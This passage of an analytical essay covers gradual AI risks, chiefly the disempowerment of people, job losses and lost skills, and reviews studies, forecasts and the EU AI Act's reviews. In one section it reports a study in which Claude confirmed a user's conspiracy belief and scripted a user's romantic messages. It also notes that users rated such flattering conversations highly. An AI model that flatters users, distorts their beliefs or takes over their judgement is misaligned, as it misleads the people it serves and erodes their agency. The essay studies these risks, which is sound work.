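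Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals attack power grids through networks of hijacked household devices. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might cope with any of these problems alone, but together they leave it too fragile to absorb another shock.

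| Hypothesis | What happens | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | A powerful AI system acts abruptly | Extinction or permanent ruin |
| Accumulative | Smaller harms weaken society | A further shock causes irreversible collapse |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions need people less and less | People lose influence for good, perhaps without any collapse |

The accumulative hypothesis closely resembles IRGC's ball in a cup, with society's resilience as the depth of the cup. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also treats a gradual loss of control as the product of many interacting parties, with resilience weakening before a critical event. But Kasirzadeh does not estimate where the critical thresholds lie, and a thought experiment can show only that such a collapse is conceivable. Gradual disempowerment fits IRGC's picture less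 well, because it could end in a society where shops, courts and elections all continue without any visible breakdown.

### Who would lose influence

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that some people would keep their power. Even if nobody earned wages, shareholders would still own companies and could have AI invest for them. Davidson therefore expects wealth and power to become concentrated among fewer people. He guesses that extreme concentration of power is about ten times more likely than a future in which all humans lose power even though AI does what its developers want.

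Owners might keep legal title to their property but lose control of it. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king does not decide how the government spends it. Shareholders could end up in a similar position if AI systems ran their companies in ways too complicated for shareholders to question. But English kings did not lose their power unnoticed. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded in 1649. The comparison therefore fits an open struggle for power better than a gradual loss of control that few people notice.

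For most people, it would make little difference whether AI systems or a few hundred owners had taken their influence. Davidson's objection is a good reason to doubt that everyone would lose power, but it doesn't remove the threat to collective agency. The objection also matters for the remedy, because a population can tax or overthrow an elite more easily than it can reverse a process that nobody controls.

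Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to work out when people would keep enough leverage. People and AI systems divide a fixed stock of resources. If AI makes resources *s* times as productive in human hands, people need a share of only 1/*s* to live as well as they did before AI. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full output that AI could produce without human help. An AI system that cares nothing for people gains from cooperating only if what it keeps exceeds *θ*. Provided that a share of 1/*s* is also enough to keep people working, both sides can come out ahead only if

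*θ* < 1 − 1/*s*

With *s* at 4, people need a quarter of the resources, and a bargain that benefits both sides is possible if AI alone can produce less than 75 per cent of its full output. This condition does not depend on how capable AI is, so people can prosper alongside very capable AI as long as it still needs them. Once AI no longer needs people, they can secure their quarter only if they can destroy more than a quarter of what AI could produce. Otherwise they depend on AI caring about them.

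The model seems to rely on the assumption that AI systems have goals of their own, which Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require. But Mohseni points out that if AI remains a tool, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls it. The same condition then describes how much the rest of the population can demand from AI's owners.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because human leaders are often selfish or incompetent, and AI that reliably served people's interests might give people more control over what happens to them. This is a strong argument against measuring agency by the number of decisions humans make. It is weaker if people cannot find out whose interests the AI serves.

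Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the harm but omit feedback that would slow it. People organise when they lose jobs or autonomy. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI. Countries also have different laws and welfare systems, so outcomes may differ between them. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives.

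Resistance to machines has a mixed record. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery from 1811, failed after the government sent troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 were more successful, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that the machines did not return on the old scale. But employers still needed the work that both groups did. Kulveit and colleagues expect protest to become less effective once employers and governments no longer need the protesters, and they note that AI surveillance could help a government stop unrest before it spreads.

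### What happens to people who rely on AI

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of personal agency so far. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic.

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote every message a user sent to a romantic partner, including the emojis, and said how many hours to wait before replying. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next.

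Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018 per cent, where they often regretted a message that Claude had drafted.

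These rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from "none" to "severe". A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level unless the human chose "severe". The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not see someone becoming dependent over months.

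In a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the potential for harm increased between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Their ratings were below average when they had come to regret an action, but still above average when they had adopted a false belief. User approval is therefore a poor safeguard, especially if companies train their models on it.

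Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured skill directly in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The doctors examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI system that points out adenomas, the doctors found at least one in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the following three months, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations they did without AI.

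If AI caused the whole difference, six more patients in every hundred went home with an undetected growth when doctors examined them without it. But the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors were also busier in the second period, when they did 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, up from 795. They may have been tired and looked less carefully. The study is therefore only weak evidence that three months with AI reduced their skill, though it is a good reason to test for lost skill elsewhere.

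Experiments give firmer evidence that AI can hinder people from acquiring a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a later quiz, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the group without AI averaged 67 per cent. The AI group was not reliably faster at the task. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code.

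The design of the tool matters as well. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the control group in practice sessions but 17 per cent worse in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints from teachers instead of answers improved practice results even more and did almost no harm to exam results.

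None of these studies measured influence over an institution. A programmer who scores badly on a quiz can still vote, strike or sue. Losing a skill does not necessarily reduce even personal agency. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. People could also lose collective agency while keeping all their skills, if employers and governments no longer needed those skills.

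Small effects on individuals can matter for a population when they are in the same direction. Suppose chatbots change the votes of 1 per cent of a million voters. If the 10,000 changes are random, they mostly cancel out, and the net shift is typically about 100 votes. If they all favour the same party, the shift is 10,000. The rate measured in individual conversations would be 1 per cent in both cases. Sharma and colleagues suggest that competition could also link individual and population effects, since teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work no longer reflects what their human members value.

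### Choosing to delegate

A patient who follows a doctor's advice gives up a decision but usually gets more of what they want. Sharma and colleagues therefore count deference as disempowerment only if it leads people to false beliefs, values that are not their own, or actions they would reject. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it, so temporary dependence on AI does not qualify.

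This is the right test, but it is harder to apply than it looks, because whether one person can stop relying on AI often depends on what others do. Someone who lets AI prepare a tax return can do it by hand next year. But if everyone freely chooses to use AI, the government may write tax rules so complicated that nobody can do it by hand. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the legal system, which people can hardly use without a lawyer.

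Free choice is also weaker evidence when the choice affects the chooser's judgement. The users who adopted false beliefs were pleased with the conversations that had misled them, so asking whether they wanted to continue would not have revealed a problem. Delegation is fairly safe when people can check the results independently and still have someone able to take over, but much riskier with neither safeguard.

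### A loss without an agreed measure

The first criterion in Nursimulu's definition is whether a risk's growth is hard to see. Gradual disempowerment would be very hard to see, since output and incomes could rise throughout. Researchers also have not agreed on what to measure to detect it.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that AI produces and the complexity of laws. These indicators are useful but mostly measure how much AI does. A company might let AI make 90 per cent of its purchases within limits that the directors set and understand. Another might let AI make only one decision a year, about which business to be in. The first company would score far higher, but its directors would have kept more control.

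*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale of human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). Nobody has calibrated the scale, and it doesn't specify how to count unequally distributed influence. One dictator with full influence and nine subjects with none average 0.1, the same as ten people with a tenth each. A better measure would record how often people overrule an AI system when they disagree with it, whether their decision stands, and whether they can do the work without the system. The Polish study measured the last of these for a single skill.

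The definition also requires losses in deaths or money, so it excludes the case where people stay rich and healthy but lose all say over their future. It would include the worse case where they can no longer afford food or energy. This is a fault in the definition, because most people would regard permanent rule by a machine or a small elite as a catastrophe even if they were well paid.

### A threshold nobody has found

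The definition's remaining condition is a possible regime shift. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of tipping points among the questions for future research. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that institutions would no longer choose to do it. The idea is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that such a threshold exists. The cost could instead rise steadily, without suddenly becoming prohibitive.

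Whether there is a threshold may depend on how people regain influence. If they can reclaim decisions one by one, for instance by switching off an assistant, human control would behave like the model population whose animals breed without looking for a partner. It would shrink as the pressure to delegate grew and recover when the pressure eased. But people may need help from others who still have influence, such as judges, unions or independent newspapers. Human control would then behave like the population whose animals must find a partner. It could collapse suddenly, and easing the pressure would not restore it once too few people had any influence left.

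No one has measured which pattern is closer to the truth, but real societies probably have some of both. A person can on their own stop using a chatbot, but needs a court or a political movement to make a ministry stop. The backlash that Jedlička expects would add damping feedback and make a collapse less likely, at least while people remain free to organise. Mohseni's model has a different kind of threshold, one without hysteresis. A mutually beneficial bargain becomes impossible when AI can produce 75 per cent of its full output alone, but becomes possible again if that figure drops to 70.

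Arnscheidt and colleagues note that scholars dispute how others have applied the idea of tipping points to societies, so caution is sensible here too. The erosion of agency, like the loss of work, meets Nursimulu's condition only because the condition includes the word "may". Kasirzadeh's hypothesis meets it more directly because it includes a collapse, but the collapse is an assumption.

### When the means of correction wear away

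IRGC's remedies for slow risks rely on people who can notice a change, understand it and persuade someone to act. Horizon scanners have to recognise a weak signal, navigators have to explain it to managers, and scheduled reviews need reviewers who can tell whether a rule is working. Unlike most slow risks, the erosion of human agency could weaken these abilities in the people and institutions that are supposed to detect it. The disappearance of the northern cod, by contrast, did not make Canada's scientists worse at counting fish, and they eventually corrected their estimates.

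Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a month and gets 10 of them wrong. A skilled reviewer catches 8 of the errors and misses 2. After some years of approving nearly everything, the reviewer catches only 5 and misses 5. The organisation now records 5 errors a month instead of 8, so the system seems to have improved, although more than twice as many errors get through. A manager who relied on those records might decide the reviewer was no longer needed.

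Institutions can lose the ability to correct themselves in a similar way. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which having a formal channel for objections makes it easier to delegate more decisions to AI, even if the objections change nothing. For example, a ministry could hold every review that IRGC recommends, but if AI prepares the evidence and summarises the complaints, officials could end up approving results they cannot judge.

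Davidson, by contrast, argues that because the process is slow, much of the work can wait. He expects that people will understand the problem better once it begins and can use powerful AI to help solve it. Waiting is reasonable for problems that leave people's judgement and influence intact, but it is risky here because it relies on people being at least as able to do the work later. AI advisers could make up for lost human skill, but only if people could tell good advisers from bad ones.

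Davidson's best reply is that AI honest enough to trust would tell people what they were losing, but he also describes how this could fail. In his most pessimistic scenario, people increasingly prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term dangers, and they treat warnings from users of more truthful systems as attacks on their status. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied give this scenario some support, though approving of a flattering conversation is much less extreme than a whole society refusing to hear bad news.

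Societies have recovered from losing their means of correction before. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after decades of authoritarian rule, and East Germans brought down a government that had spied on them for forty years. But those governments needed educated workers and obedient soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would remove this dependence. If it did, past recoveries would be weak evidence that societies could recover again.

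The loss is unlikely to happen everywhere at once. Some professions and countries will adopt AI later than others, and comparing them with early adopters can show what the early adopters have lost. The Polish researchers could detect a decline only because doctors still did some examinations without AI. Keeping some work free of AI for comparison means giving up some of AI's benefits, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put those who do this at a growing disadvantage.

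## Whether the governance principles can work for AI

IRGC designed its advice for risks that develop slowly, and wrote in 2018 that such risks give an organisation time to prepare long-term strategies. Monitoring and scheduled revision also take time, and forecasters disagree widely about how much time there will be with AI.

### How much time there is

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects there to be very little time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

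Their main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI itself causes about 80 per cent of the acceleration. This surprised the forecasters, because less than three months earlier even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November below 4 per cent. They have not worked out why the model was wrong.

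A larger panel expects a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms a very good professional at 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes before 2039. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. The experts disagree a lot, however. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that in the same panel's earlier forecasts, differences between experts made up about half of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty the other half.

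Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts. The panel's experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that experts had underestimated it, skilled general forecasters had underestimated it more, and the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. But a good record over 18 months is limited evidence about the next decade. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that many sceptics remain.

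The forecasts also concern what AI can do, not what happens to workers. The panel's definition allows AGI to cost five times as much as human labour, and at that price most employers would keep their staff. But companies can stop hiring juniors long before AI can do every job. The dates are only a rough guide to when displacement might become severe, but they can be compared with the timetable of the European Union's AI Act, which includes planned reviews.

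| Date | Forecast or legal deadline |
|---|---|
| 2027 | AI can probably replace the best AI researchers (Lifland and colleagues) |
| December 2027 | The Act's rules for listed high-risk uses begin to apply |
| End of 2027 | 35–65 per cent chance that AI can do all white-collar work (Lifland and colleagues) |
| August 2028 | First report on whether to extend the Act's high-risk areas |
| August 2029 | First review of the whole Act, repeated every four years |
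| 2050 | Median date for AGI, if it arrives this century (Forecasting Research Institute) |

If the panel's median forecast is right, the European Commission will have reviewed the whole Act six times before AGI arrives. But Lifland and colleagues' forecast implies that AI may be able to do all office work before the first review. Planning for the midpoint, about 2038, would be a decade too late if the shorter forecast is right.

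Whether a risk is slow depends on how quickly the institution in charge can respond. A central bank that meets every six weeks could adjust to AI many times in five years, but a school system needs more than a decade to educate a single child. IRGC allows for this by recognizing that how early a warning has to come depends partly on how quickly managers can start to intervene. Governments can prepare for both forecasts by starting now on the measures that take longest to set up and deciding in advance what evidence would trigger them.

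### Monitoring people as well as models

Most monitoring of advanced AI covers individual models. Chin notes that leading developers' safety frameworks generally test for certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build weapons. These tests cannot detect a decline in hiring or human skill, because such declines come from millions of people using many models, each of which may work as intended.

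Several organisations track parts of the social effects. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covered both labour markets and human autonomy in its 2026 edition. But it summarises existing studies, so it is only as current as those studies. Statistical offices collect new data. The US Census Bureau, for example, surveys businesses about their use of AI every two weeks. Developers have the most detailed records. Anthropic publishes regular reports on which tasks people give its models and how much of the work they hand over. But a developer can stop publishing such reports if they become embarrassing, and it sees only what users type, not whether they later lose a job or a skill.

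Payroll records and official surveys could support a reasonable warning system for work. There is no equivalent for human agency, and people disagree even on the direction of change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 58 per cent of experts expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years. Among the public, 37 per cent expected improvement and 39 per cent expected decline. Both views could be right, since people may make better decisions with AI and worse ones without it.

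Airports already use a method that could measure part of this. Their X-ray machines sometimes insert a false image of a weapon into the picture of a passenger's bag to check whether the screener notices. An organisation could plant known mistakes among an AI system's decisions in the same way. Suppose it plants 100 a year and reviewers normally catch 80. Chance alone would usually keep the result between 72 and 88, so a fall to 50 would show that the reviewers had become worse at spotting mistakes or had stopped looking. An ordinary record of caught errors can't show this. The test would measure only the oversight of routine decisions, not whether citizens still influence their government.

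### Warning signs agreed in advance

Monitoring would be easier to act on if people agreed beforehand what to look for. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a way to choose early-warning signs for AI, which they call canaries. Surveys about when AI will reach a given level show that experts disagree, but not why or what would change their minds.

The method starts with researchers asking a varied group of experts which developments would have to come before the event. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people about what they know. A machine-learning researcher, for instance, can describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and overcoming each limit becomes a milestone. The experts next draw a diagram in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first allows progress on the second. Finally, they look for the canaries, which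 are milestones that support many others.

Suppose a government wants to know when companies might stop training junior accountants. Its experts could identify five milestones:

| Milestone | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| AI reliably finds its own mistakes | Day-long tasks, insurance and unsupervised routine work |
| AI completes day-long tasks without help | Unsupervised routine work |
| Insurers cover accounts that no person has checked | Unsupervised routine work |
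| Firms let AI do routine work unsupervised | An end to hiring trainees |
| Firms stop hiring trainees | A later shortage of experts |

The best early warning sign is AI's ability to find its own mistakes, because it directly supports three other milestones. The insurers' decision supports only one, but it would be a useful second sign because it is public and easy to date.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on progress towards AI that can do everything people can. One candidate canary was flexible memory, the ability to store information and revise it later, which AI would need to keep learning and carry out long plans. They also applied the method to language models that could undermine democracy. They want the warnings to give citizens time to debate a technology before it spreads, for example in citizens' juries. They distinguish this from consultations that merely legitimise a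 decision already made.

This is a better starting point for AI than the statistical signals that ecologists use, because it doesn't need a long record of a stable system. But Cremer and Whittlestone call it a prototype, and the diagram can be no more accurate than the experts' understanding. If AI reaches several milestones at once, or skips one, the warning may come too late. Their list of abilities that AI lacked in 2021 included reading comprehension and mathematical reasoning. Both have improved greatly since, but no government had committed to act when they did. A canary would be much more useful if officials had already agreed on a response to it, such as opening a retraining fund when insurers start to cover unchecked accounts.

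### The AI Act's reviews

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk, which places extra obligations on providers and users. Article 112 requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also report on whether the high-risk list needs new areas and whether supervision works. The Act therefore includes the planned review that IRGC recommends, on a shorter cycle than most laws.

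The annual review has so far produced little. According to digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a summary on a Portuguese government website, the Commission found one possible gap, AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. Negotiators had agreed on 7 May to ban these systems, before the summary appeared in June, so politicians did not need the review to identify the gap. The Commission had too little experience to judge whether other practices should be banned. It had received no reports of breaches, but this meant little because the rules for enforcing the bans did not yet apply.

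The EU can amend the AI Act quickly, without waiting for a scheduled review. The Commission proposed amendments on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the final *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. The original Act took more than three years.

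Legislators can amend a law quickly to delay protections as well as to add them. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator, gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for the new bans, but the amendments also postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission will therefore have only eight months of experience with those rules when it reports in August 2028. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, describes the amendments as part of a programme to simplify EU digital law and boost innovation. Legislators may have had good reasons to give companies more time, but an adaptive law depends on evidence from its use, so postponing the rules also postpones the evidence for the next revision.

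The Act covers only parts of the two gradual harms. Its high-risk list includes AI that selects job applicants or evaluates workers, but not AI that makes their jobs unnecessary. The Act bans some manipulative techniques that impair people's ability to make informed decisions and cause significant harm. The Commission also plans to monitor chatbots that offer emotional support, which could help it detect some kinds of dependence. The Commission can on its own add uses within existing high-risk areas, but adding a new area requires legislation.

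A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply with the Act. Chin reports that it specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation overlaps with the erosion of personal agency, but people can also lose skills by relying on an honest and helpful assistant. In the code, loss of control mainly concerns whether people can direct or shut down a model. Chin treats gradual loss of control as a separate risk. The code doesn't list labour or agency among the four, but companies must also look for other risks to society, which may include harms to either.

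The code's criteria for choosing systemic risks include how hard the harm is to reverse, which would favour including the erosion of agency, and high velocity, which counts against any slow risk. Leaving out job losses is defensible, because a model developer can't set unemployment benefits or reform schools. The omission of lost skill and judgement is harder to defend, since experiments have shown that an assistant's design affects how much its users learn.

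### Who could be the navigator

IRGC wants a navigator to make sure that somebody in an organisation is responsible for each systemic risk. Its example of a navigator is the transition team that prepares a new American president's staff for office. Such a team works for a leader who wants its help, while competing AI developers and states have no common leader. A developer's safety team can advise the developer, but the workers who lose their jobs to AI work for the developer's customers.

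Competition is a serious obstacle to controlling the pace of AI. A company that paused alone would mostly give its rivals time to catch up, and a government that restrained its own companies would worry about foreign ones. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, which can give governments a shared account of the evidence but cannot make any of them slow down.

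The lack of international agreement is much less of an obstacle to dealing with the consequences. A country that supports its displaced workers, or checks that its doctors can still work without AI, gets most of the benefit itself, even if no other country does the same. It could therefore appoint a national navigator without waiting for a treaty. The role could be modelled on the Dutch Delta Commissioner, but with responsibility for jobs and skills instead of floods. The navigator would need access to payroll data and to developers' usage records.

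IRGC's work on AI offers no alternative. Its 2018 report *The Governance of Decision-Making Algorithms* dealt mainly with problems of particular systems, such as bias, unexplained decisions and unclear liability, and a 2019 report covered fake videos. These are useful subjects, but a fair, accurate and accountable system can still replace a company's junior staff. The 2018 guidelines on systemic risk recommend using AI to make sense of connections when developing scenarios. Officials who use AI to study its own effects would need people who can check the results.

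### Support, skills and a way back

Many economists think workers and companies will adapt to AI well enough on their own, as they did to earlier machines, so special measures would waste money. This is a strong argument against expensive, permanent programmes, but a much weaker one against measures that cost little unless the harm occurs.

Income support can work this way. Suppose a country with 10 million workers promises 20,000 euros a year to anyone whom AI displaces. If adaptation succeeds and only 1 per cent need help, the programme costs 2 billion euros a year. If 20 per cent need it, the cost rises to 40 billion, but the country would then be in an emergency. A tax on wages would bring in less just as claims rose, so a tax on profits would be a safer way to fund the programme.

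Existing support can miss a gradual decline in employment. In the United States, a programme provides up to 13 extra weeks of unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Under its basic rule, the share of insured workers drawing benefits must average at least 5 per cent over 13 weeks and be at least 20 per cent above its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. If the share starts at 5 per cent and rises by a tenth every year, it reaches 13 per cent after ten years without ever meeting the second condition, because each year's figure is only about 15 per cent above the average of the previous two. Some states have adopted an additional rule that would catch such a rise. Even so, graduates who can't find a first job usually can't claim, because eligibility depends on past work. Governments could fix both problems now without knowing which forecast is right.

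Keeping up human skills can itself cause harm. Suppose AI helps doctors find growths in six more patients per hundred, but without practice the doctors become six per hundred worse at working alone. If they do a tenth of their examinations without AI to stay in practice, then in every 1,000 examinations they miss six growths that AI would have helped them find. As preparation for breakdowns, this practice prevents more missed growths than it causes only if AI is unavailable more than a tenth of the time. Practice on recorded examinations with known answers would take time but harm nobody. IRGC similarly recommends simulations where mistakes would be very damaging or irreversible.

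An organisation can also introduce AI in a way it can reverse. IRGC cites the adaptive licensing of medicines in Europe, where regulators can first approve a drug for a limited group and widen its use as evidence arrives. A welfare office could do the same with AI, one district at a time. Suppose it replaces 90 of 100 caseworkers and keeps ten who still handle cases themselves. If each can train four people a year, the office has 50 caseworkers after one year and can return to 100 during the second. If it keeps nobody, it has to find trainers elsewhere, and there may be none if every other office has done the same. Keeping the ten caseworkers gives up a tenth of the possible savings on staff, but makes it realistic to reverse the change. A company under pressure from cheaper rivals might not make that choice unless a regulator required every company to.

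These measures protect incomes and skills better than they protect people's collective influence. A worker who receives government payments instead of wages can still live decently, but can no longer threaten to strike. Laws that guarantee people a share of AI companies, or the right to have a person review official decisions, might preserve some influence, but a government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal them. People who lose their collective influence may be unable to win it back, so there is more reason to act early to protect influence than to protect income.
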